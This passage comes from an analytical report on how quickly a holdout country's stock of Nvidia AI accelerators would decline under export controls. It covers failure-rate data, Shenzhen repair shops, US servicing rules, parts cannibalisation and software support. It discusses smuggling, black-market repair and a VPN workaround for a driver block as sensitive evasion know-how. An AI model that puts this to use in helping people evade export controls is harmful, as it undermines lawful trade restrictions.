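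Cui and colleagues' count also leaves out the period before Delta opened to users, when the operators tested the machine heavily and replaced faulty hardware. Errors were about ten times as frequent in that period as they were later. This fits what engineers call a bathtub curve, in which failures are frequent at first, stay low for a long time, and then rise as parts wear out. Leaving out the early failures is right for a holdout's existing chips, because most of them are already past that stage. The more serious gap is that the count can't show when wear sets in, because Delta's A100s were observed for less than two and a half years and its H100s for five months.

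### Titan after three years

The longest published record comes from Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge that ran from late 2012 to August 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X accelerators. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that Titan at first had about one failure a week, when its operators had expected one a day. Even if every failure had destroyed a GPU, the loss rate would have been about 0.3% a year.

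Failures on Titan began to rise in mid-2015, and at the worst point it was losing 12 servers a day, each with one GPU. At that rate it would have lost 23% of its GPUs in a year. In late 2016 investigators found a manufacturing fault on the circuit board; the GPU chip itself was sound. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, by Wang, Oral and colleagues, identifies the faulty part as a resistor that lacked protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide slowly formed on the resistor until it stopped conducting. This could happen even to an idle GPU if the power was on, and the only fix was to replace the whole module.

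Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by then, but the laboratory still obtained enough replacements, some newly manufactured, to change 9,500 GPUs by July 2017. It chose which GPUs to replace using an Nvidia model that predicted failures from age, position and exposure to heat. Heat was the main factor, and the model was more than 90% accurate at the peak of the crisis.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 19,319 GPUs that were installed in Titan before 2016. It counted only the first failure of each GPU, and only two types of failure, both typical of the bad resistor. The server lost contact with 1,127 GPUs, and another 3,093 had a memory error that could not be corrected. The other 15,099 GPUs, or 78%, had no recorded failure of either type. Many of the failures happened when the GPUs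 were around three and a half years old.

GPUs in the top third of a cabinet failed sooner than those lower down, where the cooling air was colder. GPUs in rows near a wall also tended to fail sooner, probably because heat escaped less easily there. This pattern fits the results of Nvidia's model, although the researchers inferred temperature from position.

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation in total for the machine. Dividing the 4,220 first failures by 100,000 gives an average failure rate of roughly 4% a year. This average hides the change from 0.3% to more than 20%, and it is probably too low for GPUs with the bad resistor, because the laboratory removed thousands of them before they could fail.

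Modern accelerators will not have that resistor, so Titan's 4% is a poor forecast for H100s. Titan is more useful as evidence that a large fleet can look almost perfect for two and a half years and then start losing a dozen machines a day. This can happen because thousands of identical modules share any hidden defect and reach the critical age together. Most of China's chips arrived in 2024 or later, so they will pass three and a half years from about mid-2027 onwards. Nobody has published comparable records for large numbers of A100s or H100s at that age. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) still used Titan's data to test a new method for predicting accelerator failures.

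### IBM's 2–5% a month, and Blackwell

The highest hardware failure rate cited is 2–5% a month. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures while running AI models, attributes this figure to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), IBM's account of its own computing clusters. According to *ReviveMoE*, many of these failures required repair by the vendor.

IBM's figure is a closer measure of physical breakage than Meta's counts of interruptions, because a fault that needs repair by the vendor is more serious than one that a reset fixes. But it covers hardware failures in general, so the broken part may be a network card, disk or power supply rather than an accelerator. One broken part can also put several working accelerators out of use. And machines sent to the vendor for repair usually come back. IBM's Vela cluster started work in 2022 and roughly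 doubled in size a year later. If 5% of the original machines had failed each month without being repaired, only about 30% would have been running after two years.

IBM's rate indicates how much repair work a cluster may need. At that rate, a holdout with 10,000 servers would have 200 to 500 hardware failures every month. These failures are a maintenance cost if the vendor helps with repairs, but without that help some would become permanent losses. How many would depend on who else can do the repairs.

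Evidence about Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is thin. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported in August 2025 that Blackwell racks were unreliable and that the backplane, the wiring that connects a rack's 72 accelerators, was causing downtime. No operator appears to have published a replacement rate for Blackwell chips since then. A backplane fault can idle many working accelerators at once, so these racks may depend more on skilled repair than older eight-GPU servers do. However, new designs often have early faults that manufacturers later fix, as Delta's experience with the H100's links and co-processor suggests.

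### "Three years at most"

The popular claim that a data-centre GPU lasts one to two years, or three at most, came with no failure data. It seems to go back to 2024, when the investment newsletter Tech Fund quoted an unnamed specialist at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the news site Tom's Hardware picked up the remark. The specialist was talking about GPUs at 60–70% utilisation.

The field records fit the claim badly. Delta lost four of its 448 A100s in 895 days, when it would have lost hundreds if most GPUs died within two years. Its utilisation of 51% was somewhat below the range in the claim, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. Most of Titan's original GPUs worked for more than three years despite a serious manufacturing defect, and the ones the laboratory replaced as a precaution were mostly about four years old.

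The specialist's claim is very probably wrong as a general statement about physical life, though some GPUs in hot, badly cooled halls may wear out in three years. The specialist may also have meant economic life, or how long a large cloud company wants to keep a GPU, but even by that measure many older chips still earn money for their owners.

### From loss rates to half-lives

A yearly loss rate is easier to judge as a half-life, the time until half the stock is gone. If a constant fraction *d* of the remaining chips fails each year and no new ones arrive, the stock after *t* years is

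*K*(*t*) = *K*(0) × e^(−*dt*).

Setting *K*(*t*) to half of *K*(0) gives a half-life of ln 2 ÷ *d*, or about 0.69 ÷ *d*. This treats *d* as a continuous rate, which makes little difference when *d* is small. The table applies the formula to the rates above and counts every failure as permanent, even where that is clearly false.

| Rate | What the rate counts | Half-life | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
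| 0.45% a year | Replacements on Delta | 154 years | 98% |
| 1% a year | Top of Delta's confidence interval | 69 years | 95% |
| 4% a year | First failures among Titan's original GPUs | 17 years | 82% |
| 9% a year | Llama 3 interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 7.7 years | 64% |
| 23% a year | Titan's losses at their peak | 3 years | 31% |
| 2% a month | Low end of IBM's hardware failures | 2.9 years | 30% |
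| 5% a month | High end of IBM's hardware failures | 1.2 years | 5% |

The formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than young ones, but Titan's chips failed more often as they aged, so we shouldn't expect half of Delta's chips to still be working in 154 years. The long half-lives mean that random failures will remove few chips over the next several years, and that something else, such as wear or a shared defect, will determine how long the stock lasts. The five-year column is therefore more useful, though five years is still longer than anyone observed the chips on Delta.

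About 1% a year seems a reasonable central guess for the permanent loss rate in an ordinary, well-maintained fleet of A100s or H100s, with perhaps 3–4% for chips that are used more heavily and run hotter. The 3–4% figure is a judgement, since no published study measures replacements in a busy commercial data centre. A rate of 9% is a pessimistic assumption, useful for testing whether a conclusion still holds.

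China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents would lose 20,000 a year at a 1% annual failure rate and 180,000 at 9%. Even half the estimated inflow from domestic production and smuggling would add chips equal to more than a quarter of the stock each year, which is higher than Titan's worst loss rate.

A small holdout with no new chips would be more exposed to hardware failures. If it began with 100,000 accelerators and lost 1% a year, it would have 95,000 after five years. If its accelerators failed at the lower of IBM's rates and nobody could repair them, it would have only 30,000.

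## Repair and spare parts without the manufacturer

Most faults that stop a server leave its accelerators intact. If a fan seizes, a power supply burns out or a cable works loose, the server can run again once someone repairs or replaces the part. A holdout that lost the manufacturer's help would have to find its own parts and technicians, and how quickly its stock of working accelerators shrank would depend on how well it did this.

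### Common parts and scarce ones

| Part | Who makes it | Options for an owner under embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Fans, power supplies, coolant pumps | Many firms, including Chinese ones | Buy replacements or close substitutes |
| Server memory and storage drives | A handful of large makers, some of them Chinese | Buy new or used |
| Optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for fibre cables | Several firms, with Chinese ones among the largest | Buy new |
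| Ethernet switches | Several firms, including Huawei | Buy new, perhaps after redesigning part of the network |
| Small components on the accelerator's board, such as power regulators | Many firms | Pay a repair shop to replace them |
| Switches for Nvidia's own links between chips | Nvidia | Salvage or smuggle |
| The processor and its high-bandwidth memory | The chip designer, with TSMC and three memory makers | Salvage or smuggle |

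China could get most of these parts at home. A small holdout would have to import nearly all of them, but Chinese firms would sell it the more common ones. These parts have a considerable effect on how much of a cluster is running on a given day. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, GPUs and their memory caused only slightly more than half of the unplanned interruptions.

The processor is much harder to replace because it shares a package with its high-bandwidth memory, and thousands of microscopic connections join the two. A repair shop can lift the package off its board, but it can't realistically open the package to change one stack of memory. An owner whose package has failed therefore needs another accelerator. A smuggled accelerator could be used either as a spare or to enlarge the stock, so a ban on spare processors adds nothing to a ban on chips.

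### Shenzhen's repair shops

By mid-2025, Chinese firms were repairing restricted Nvidia chips as an ordinary business. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg that July, cites two repair firms in Shenzhen. They said about a dozen small companies offered the service, mostly for H100s but also for A100s and other models. The US has barred sales of H100s and A100s to China since September 2022, but buying, selling and repairing them is legal there.

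One of the firms had repaired gaming graphics cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners soon set up a separate company for the work, and by the time of the report that company was repairing up to 500 chips a month. It had a room for 256 servers, where it tested repaired chips under conditions like those in customers' data centres, and it charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. The other firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price.

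The usual jobs are testing software, repairing fans, tracing faults in the circuit board or memory, and replacing broken parts. Neither firm gave a success rate, which matters because some jobs are far easier than others. A technician can cheaply replace a fan or a power regulator on an H100 but cannot fix a dead processor.

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere, it usually replaces defective GPUs under warranty, which normally lasts three years. A spokesperson told Reuters that only Nvidia and its authorised partners could give customers the support they needed, and that using restricted products without that support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

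Nvidia has an interest in discouraging people from buying smuggled chips, and prices in China contradict the economic part of its statement. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that by June 2026, servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price there, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight chips, each is worth about $10,000, up from about $3,400. A $2,800 repair would have cost most of the chip's old value, and many owners would have thrown the chip away, but it costs little more than a quarter of the new value. Refusing to sell new chips therefore gives owners a reason to repair old ones, which partly offsets the refusal's effect on the stock of chips.

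Later reporting suggests that the technical skills are also common. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the American hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus, describes independent Chinese shops that salvage components from dead boards and rebuild export-controlled cards with more memory than Nvidia's versions. One man the outlet met in China considered removing a GPU from its board and replacing the solder balls underneath a minor job.

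Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a summary of a Tom's Hardware story, describes workshops that move processors and memory from gaming cards onto server cards. It reports an estimate of thousands of cards a day, but the estimate is based on a leaked video. The work is easier than repairing an H100, because the donor cards presumably work and their memory chips sit separately on the board, but it requires much of the same equipment and soldering skill.

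### Repair capacity against expected failures

The two firms that spoke to Reuters could together repair up to 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. If each of the dozen or so firms could repair 200 to 500 a month, their combined capacity was roughly 29,000 to 72,000 a year. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* makes a similar extrapolation. Such estimates may be too high, because the firms that spoke to Reuters could well be among the larger ones.

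These shops mainly serve owners of smuggled chips, since Huawei can look after its own products and Nvidia can legally support some of the chips that it sold to China. If Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents represents that many chips, the number needing repair would be:

| Share of chips that need repair | Repairs a year |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | 6,600 |
| 4% a year | 26,000 |
| 9% a year | 59,000 |
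| Each chip once every five years | 132,000 |
| Each chip once every two years | 330,000 |

The two known repair firms could handle a 1% failure rate by themselves. The whole repair trade could probably handle 4%, and might handle 9% at the top of its range. Failure records from large American clusters suggest a permanent failure rate of 1% to 4%.

The bottom two rows of the table are based on industry sources who told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs a repair. They also said that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years and were failing more often. If they are right about the typical GPU, the repair trade would have to grow several times over as the chips that arrived in 2024 and 2025 aged. But repairers see only the GPUs that break, so their view is skewed, and their figure presumably includes faults that are cheap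 to fix, such as worn fans.

The repair trade could grow quickly if needed. The larger firm went from repairing no AI chips to repairing 500 a month in well under a year, and the gaming-card workshops have people who can do similar work. If 4% of chips failed each year and the shops restored two-thirds of them, only about 1.3% of chips would be permanently lost each year.

A smaller holdout would have no such trade at first. It could send broken chips to Shenzhen, if China was willing to help, or hire technicians from there. With 100,000 accelerators and a 4% annual failure rate, it would need 4,000 repairs a year, fewer than the larger Shenzhen firm alone could do in 2025.

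### American rules on servicing

American export rules treat legally exported chips differently from smuggled ones. General Prohibition Ten, in *Part 736* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, forbids anyone to service, buy, store or use an item knowing that it was exported in violation of the rules, and no exception overrides it. In principle, this covers the Shenzhen shops and all their customers. The United States can do little to enforce the prohibition inside China, but it binds Nvidia and is a serious risk for any foreign repair company that also wants American business.

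Suppliers can send replacement parts for legally exported equipment without a new licence, under a standing permission called License Exception RPL. eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, the government's unofficial online text of the rule as of August 2026, sets several conditions. Each new part must replace one old part, which must be destroyed or returned to the supplier. The new part must not improve the machine's performance. The supplier must either have exported the machine or have checked that the original export was authorised.

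A "part" can be as large as a circuit board with its components mounted, which seems to describe an accelerator module. The exception covers worn parts as well as defective ones, but it does not cover replacing a whole machine that has worn out through normal use. So an owner could in principle replace a worn server's modules one at a time, but not the whole server.

BIS's *Part 740* allows only a few licence exceptions for advanced AI chips bound for China. In the December 2025 version, these included RPL, which covers servicing and replacement parts. Chinese companies could therefore still get parts for Nvidia chips they had bought legally, unless the original export licence required a separate licence for replacements.

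Large clusters face a stricter rule. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for many kinds of chips and computer parts if the supplier knows they will help maintain or repair a supercomputer in China. RPL does not override this requirement. The regulations define a supercomputer by its total computing speed within a given space, and about 3,000 H100s packed closely together would meet the threshold for 32-bit arithmetic. A Chinese company with a few dozen servers could therefore get parts more easily than one with a large training cluster.

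The November 2026 rule on remote access may have a similar effect abroad. Morrison Foerster describes it as an end-use control, which licence exceptions generally do not override. If that is correct, a data centre in Malaysia that serves Chinese companies on a large scale would need a licence even for a replacement accelerator.

A coalition that wanted to use repairs as leverage could begin by withdrawing the RPL licence exception, which the Bureau may suspend or revoke without notice. In China this would mainly affect the roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents that Nvidia sold there officially, a fifth of the country's stock, but it could affect every chip in a country that had bought all of its chips openly.

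The exception does not allow exporters to send parts for an owner to keep as spares, unless they top up a stock that the exporting country's government authorised with the original equipment. A government that expects to be refused later would therefore do well to order spares with its servers.

### Stripping some servers to keep others running

Owners who cannot buy a part can take it from another machine, a practice engineers call cannibalisation. Suppose the main board of an eight-accelerator server fails while all its accelerators still work. If eight other servers each have one failed accelerator, technicians can replace those with the working ones. The owner then has eight complete servers and one without accelerators, instead of nine faulty servers.

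The benefit is large over a whole fleet. Take 1,000 servers, each with one main board and eight accelerators. Suppose that 2% of the boards and 1% of the accelerators fail every year, that the owner can buy neither, and that a server needs all nine parts to run. Without any swapping, the chance that a server survives the year is

0.98 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.904.

The fleet loses nearly 10% a year, and about 605 complete servers remain after five years. With swapping, the owner can run as many servers as there are working boards, since there are more than enough accelerators to fill them. After five years that number is

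1,000 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 904.

If operators fix broken machines with working parts from other broken machines, the fleet shrinks only at the failure rate of the least reliable part that nobody can buy, rather than at the sum of the failure rates of all such parts.

The 605 figure is somewhat too low, because a server with one dead accelerator can often run smaller jobs on the other seven. The 904 figure is too high for most owners, because technicians damage some parts while moving them, and an A100 module does not fit an H100 server, so the mixture of models in China makes donors harder to find. Stripping one server also removes a fifth of the capacity of a company that has five, but very little from a company that has thousands. A market in salvaged parts lets small owners share donors, and the Shenzhen shops already provide something like one.

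Failures are also easier to plan for in a large fleet. If 1% of accelerators fail each year, a fleet of 8,000 will lose about 80 in a year, and nearly always between 60 and 100 if the failures are independent. An owner can set aside 13 servers, with 104 accelerators, as donors and be fairly confident that they will last the year. A defect shared by thousands of modules, like the one on the Titan supercomputer, would upset the plan because the donors would have the same bad part.

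The owner of a large stock of eight-accelerator servers therefore seems able to keep the permanent loss rate between 1% and 4% a year without the manufacturer, if they can still run the necessary software. The rate for a well-supported fleet would not be much lower.

### Rack-scale systems

Cannibalising machines for parts is harder with the newest systems. Nvidia designed most of the GB200 rack itself, and the rack's 72 accelerators share one backplane. An owner of 10,000 accelerators can choose which to strip from 1,250 machines if they are eight-accelerator servers, but from only 139 if they are GB200 racks. Stripping one rack removes 0.7% of the fleet, though it also yields 18 compute trays and nine switch trays.

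The replaceable parts are also larger. Each board in a GB200 compute tray carries two accelerators and a general-purpose processor, so one dead chip can mean removing all three for repair. Liquid cooling is less of an obstacle, because pumps and hoses are ordinary industrial goods. But a leak can ruin several boards, and badly treated coolant gradually clogs the narrow channels in the metal plates that cool the chips.

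Software can make up for some of this by working around failed chips. *ReviveMoE* describes a system that Huawei built to do so in its own large clusters. It is for models made up of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, spread over many chips. When a chip fails, the system moves its users' requests to other chips and keeps running, even if the failed chip never returns to service. In a test on 80 Huawei processors, recovery took 10 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart. Where no other chip held a copy of the lost experts, the model could run without them, and losing one expert in 32 hardly affected its accuracy. An operator that only serves models to users can therefore tolerate a slow loss of chips without much repair work. The method was not designed for training, or for failures that take out several machines at once, such as a broken backplane.

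*Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported in November that restricted Blackwell racks had already turned up in a Chinese data centre. How well their owner can maintain them will test whether Nvidia's "nonstarter" claim is true of rack-scale equipment. Buyers can also avoid the problem of maintaining racks by getting Blackwell chips in conventional servers. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) found these on offer for up to $3.4 million, five or six times the American price. At the top price, each of a server's eight chips costs $425,000, so almost any repair would be worth trying.

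Most Nvidia chips in China are Hoppers or older, typically in eight-accelerator servers, so suppliers would gain little leverage there by withholding repairs. They would gain more over a country that is now building its first large data centres and filling them with rack-scale systems.

### Russia's airliners

No country has yet lost all outside support for its AI chips, but Russia lost Western support for its airliners in 2022. Its airlines had about 980 passenger jets, of which 515 belonged to foreign leasing companies, according to the aviation data firm Cirium. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and the European Union banned sales of aircraft and parts to Russia, and Boeing and Airbus stopped providing parts, maintenance and technical advice. Russia kept most of the leased jets and registered them at home.

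Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot had begun stripping aircraft for parts, including a nearly new Airbus A350. The Russian government had advised airlines to do this so that the rest of the foreign fleet could fly until at least 2025. Reuters later found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of parts had also reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through intermediaries in countries such as Tajikistan, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and China.

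Russian airlines' passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, then recovered to nearly 112 million in 2024. The airlines had the most trouble with their newest jets. According to Russian press reports, by late 2024 they had grounded about half of their 66 Airbus A320neo-family aircraft, largely because of problems with engines that they could not get overhauled.

AI chips resemble the airliners in that owners already have a large stock when support ends, the parts are small and valuable enough to smuggle, and a few dismantled machines can supply many others. The A320neo's engines suggest that the newest designs will be the first to go out of service, because the fewest outsiders know how to repair them.

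AI chips should be easier to keep running than aircraft in one important respect, because they can be used until they break, and a failure usually only interrupts a job. Airlines must overhaul engines on a schedule and discard certain parts after a fixed number of flights, even if the parts still work, because a failure in the air can kill people. But Russia could draw on a decades-old worldwide trade in used aircraft parts, and thousands of similar jets could potentially be stripped for more. The trade in used AI chips is young, and owners are still keeping most of theirs.

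Age also matters less for an airliner than for an AI chip. A ten-year-old jet carries as many passengers as it did when new, but an AI company with ten-year-old chips has to compete with rivals whose chips are many times faster.

### Chipmaking machines in China

Governments have restricted service for chipmaking machines more than for AI chips. An exception in American export rules allows replacement parts for legally exported accelerators, but it does not cover listed chipmaking tools in China. A supplier also needs a licence to send any item covered by those rules, however ordinary, for use in making chips at an advanced Chinese chip factory.

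The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would pressure allies to do the same by putting US restrictions on the tools of those that did not match US controls. It would bar ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from selling or servicing machines in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) says the servicing ban would cover repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese factories.

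Chipmaking machines depend on their manufacturers much more than accelerators do. A lithography machine has to position patterns to within a few billionths of a metre, and it drifts out of adjustment unless engineers keep recalibrating it. A factory has relatively few of these machines and cannot easily strip one for parts, since losing even one may slow the whole production line. Accelerators need no such recalibration, and a data centre has thousands of interchangeable ones.

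Withdrawing service from chip factories has had mixed results. American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese memory manufacturer, in October 2022, but YMTC went on to produce denser memory chips. It may have coped partly because Dutch and Japanese suppliers did not have to leave at the same time. That would explain why the MATCH Act's sponsors want allies to follow American rules, but the allies object. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch prime minister called it "extremely unwise" shortly before a summit on December 2, as the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported with evident approval in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The European Union's trade commissioner has also voiced serious concerns.

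The coalition would need the Netherlands, which is resisting a ban on servicing chipmaking machines because the ban would cost ASML, its largest technology company, a good part of its business. China is likely to provide about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026. A ban on servicing accelerators would cost suppliers much less, because Nvidia is already barred from servicing smuggled ones, but it would also achieve less. If the coalition could agree on only one of these bans, the ban on servicing chipmaking machines would probably limit China's computing power more. It would not affect existing accelerators, but it would reduce the number Huawei could add each year, which is likely to be much larger than the number that break.

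## Drivers, firmware and software support

A repaired accelerator still needs software, and Nvidia writes most of the software that runs directly on its chips. A coalition could have Nvidia stop supplying new versions to a holdout. The holdout would keep the versions it already had, so the pressure would build only as those versions became outdated.

### The layers between a program and the chip

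Suppose a researcher wants to multiply two large grids of numbers, the operation that takes up most of an AI model's running time. The researcher writes the program in a framework, usually PyTorch, which provides ready-made parts for building neural networks. To do the multiplication, PyTorch calls a mathematical library such as Nvidia's cuBLAS. The library contains kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation on the chip. It includes versions of these kernels tuned to different generations of hardware. The driver, which runs on the host computer, loads the right kernel onto the chip and starts it. Firmware, which runs on the chip or its board, boots the chip and handles tasks such as power management.

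CUDA is Nvidia's software platform. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* divides it into a toolkit for building programs and a driver for running them. The toolkit includes libraries and a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN.

| Layer | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | Anyone, since it is open source |
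| Mathematical libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Only Nvidia, though others can write substitutes |
| Compiler | Nvidia's NVCC, or the open-source LLVM | Anyone, in LLVM's case |
| Driver | Nvidia's Linux driver | Anyone for the part inside the operating system's core, which Nvidia opened in 2022 for chips from 2018 onwards; only Nvidia for the rest |
| Firmware | Software for the chip's co-processors | Only Nvidia |

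Firmware is the hardest layer for an outsider to replace. A100s and H100s check that it carries Nvidia's cryptographic signature, so owners could not load their own version even if they wrote one. But they can keep using the version they have.

### Losing updates without losing the chip

A chip keeps working after its updates end. Ordinary CUDA programs do not need Nvidia's permission to run, so an H100 with no internet connection can run the same model until the hardware breaks.

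Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software, which lets several virtual machines share one chip, runs at reduced capability until it obtains a licence, according to Nvidia. If Nvidia refused to renew these licences, customers would lose capability they already had. Ending support has a much milder effect. Nvidia stopped supporting an older type of licence server in July 2023, but the company says servers that customers had already installed kept working in read-only mode. Some researchers want future chips to stop working unless their licences are renewed, but today's A100s and H100s have no such feature.

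If a holdout with H100s lost all updates, unpatched security flaws would probably be the first problem, appearing within months. For example, FSTEC's *BDU:2025-02195 (CVE-2024-0122)* (2025), a March 2025 entry in Russia's state vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Nvidia's licensing software that could give a remote attacker access to protected information. The Russian government could read about the flaw, but the fix had to come from Nvidia. Such flaws matter less to a laboratory that trains models on an isolated network than to a cloud company that rents chips to strangers. Losing updates would therefore harm a compute haven more than it would harm most other holdouts.

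Problems with new software would come later. Programs built with any version of CUDA 13 can run on the R580 driver from August 2025 or anything newer, though some new features need a later driver. CUDA 11 and CUDA 12 each lasted about two and a half years before Nvidia released the next major version. Frameworks also keep supporting old CUDA versions for some time. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* lists a build for CUDA 12.6, and Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2025) give R525 as the minimum driver for the whole CUDA 12 series. So in principle, a PyTorch release from 2026 can run on a driver from the end of 2022.

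After perhaps three to five years, the holdout's engineers would have to do more and more of the work Nvidia's engineers do now. They would need to adapt new frameworks to the old driver, write kernels for new kinds of models, and keep the driver working with new versions of Linux. This extra work would raise the loss rate only if owners gave up on chips they could still run.

### How support normally ends

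Nvidia's older chips already go through a slower version of this process. Nvidia released Volta, the generation of the V100, in 2017. In early 2025 it declared its software support for Volta "feature-complete", meaning it would add no new features, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia starts phasing out Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*. CUDA 13.0 removed support for Volta from the compiler and libraries in August 2025, about eight years after the launch.

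R580 is the last driver branch that supports Volta. Nvidia supports ordinary production branches for one year, but R580 is a long-term branch that gets three years of security fixes and performance improvements. Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists June 2028 as the end of support for R580.

| Generation | Data-centre chip | Launch | New CUDA toolkits drop it | Driver updates end |
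|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler | K20X, K80 | 2012 | December 2022 | 2024 |
| Pascal | P100 | 2016 | August 2025 | June 2028 |
| Volta | V100 | 2017 | August 2025 | June 2028 |
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 | Still supported | Not announced |
| Hopper | H100, H200, H20 | 2022 | Still supported | Not announced |

The time from a chip generation's launch to its removal from the CUDA toolkit fell from ten years for Kepler to eight for Volta, but this may not be a trend, since CUDA 13.0 dropped three generations at once. The autumn 2026 release notes, Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*, list no further generation for removal. If Nvidia follows the Volta timetable, new toolkits will drop the A100 in about 2028 and the H100 in about 2030, and their driver updates will end in about 2031 and 2033. Most of the Nvidia chips in China are from the H100's generation, Hopper, so on that timetable ordinary ageing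 will not end their driver updates for about seven years.

V100 owners can still run any program built with CUDA 12.9 or earlier, and programmers can keep using that toolkit to write new ones. PyTorch removed Volta from its CUDA 12.8 build because new versions of cuDNN, one of Nvidia's closed libraries, had dropped support for it. It kept Volta in the CUDA 12.6 build, so V100 owners can install the new PyTorch by choosing that build. Some newer models will still run slowly, because the V100 has no hardware for bfloat16, a number format that many of them use.

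Open-source compilers can also support a chip for longer than Nvidia's own compiler does. They produce PTX, an intermediate language that Nvidia's driver translates into instructions for the installed chip. Rust Blog's *Raising the baseline for the `nvptx64-nvidia-cuda` target* (2026) announced that from July the compiler for Rust, a programming language, would require a Volta chip, such as the V100, or a newer one. The latest Rust compiler therefore still supported the V100 almost a year after Nvidia's compiler had dropped it. It no longer supported the older P100, partly because supporting so many old chips had caused defects in the Rust compiler.

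### Nvidia's withdrawal from Russia

Russia is the closest thing to a real test of what happens when Nvidia leaves a country. Nvidia stopped sales there on March 4, 2022, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. In October the company announced that it was ending all activity in Russia, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Cease All Russia Operations as Ukraine War Rages On* (2022) reported, and it closed an office that had employed more than 300 people before the war.

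The clearest damage came from licences. By July 2022 Nvidia had stopped selling and renewing licences for its vGPU software (formerly Grid) to Russian companies. *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies* (Andreikovets) relays a report by the Russian newspaper Kommersant that a server with two Nvidia cards could now serve two players at once instead of eight. The hardware still worked, but cloud-gaming prices began to rise.

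Kommersant also expected trouble for the supercomputers of Sberbank, Yandex and the telecoms operator MTS. No evidence of serious disruption seems to have emerged since. Large AI jobs depend less on this software because they use whole chips. Yandex Cloud's *Graphics accelerators (GPUs)* still lists V100s and A100s for rent.

Free software mostly stayed available. On October 23, 2024, users in Russia and Belarus could not download drivers from Nvidia's website, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia and Belarus* (2024) noted that a VPN, which hides a user's location, got around the block. Downloads worked again the next day. www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) attributed the failure to a technical error, though Nvidia did not comment. According to a report carried by the Business & Human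 Rights Resource Centre, Intel did block downloads in Russia for a time, but later restored its driver tool because of its warranty obligations.

Russian cloud companies now appear to have both the hardware and the software they need. In *Installing CUDA components*, VK Cloud tells customers to download CUDA and cuDNN from Nvidia's repository. The licensed software is also back in use. In *Installing the Linux vGPU driver and configuring the licensing token*, VK Cloud supplies the driver from its own server and a script that fetches a licence token, and tells customers to check that the status reads "Licensed". It does not explain where the licences come from. VK Cloud also lists the H200 in *About service*, though Nvidia released that chip only after leaving Russia.

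Nvidia can more easily withhold services that run on its own computers. In *Manual Account Verification Request*, a post on Nvidia's forum, a developer complained that the company's hosted AI models required phone verification and that Russia was missing from the list of countries.

Russia's users never lost driver updates for more than a day, so their experience is weak evidence about a full cut-off. It better illustrates how little a supplier withholds when it leaves a market without orders to block software. To go further, a coalition would have to make Nvidia restrict downloads, which would be difficult because CUDA is free and other companies also distribute it, as Nvidia explains. One person with access could copy a new driver for an entire country. Nvidia could instead require every customer worldwide to prove their identity before downloading anything, but that would annoy the developers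 whose loyalty to CUDA helps sell its chips.

### Maintenance by other people, and by AI

A large holdout could also write much of the missing software itself. Chinese companies already write this kind of software for Nvidia chips. In February 2025 the AI developer DeepSeek published several of its own kernels for Hopper GPUs, including one for matrix multiplication. Engineers with these skills are scarce, but AI systems can now do much of the work.

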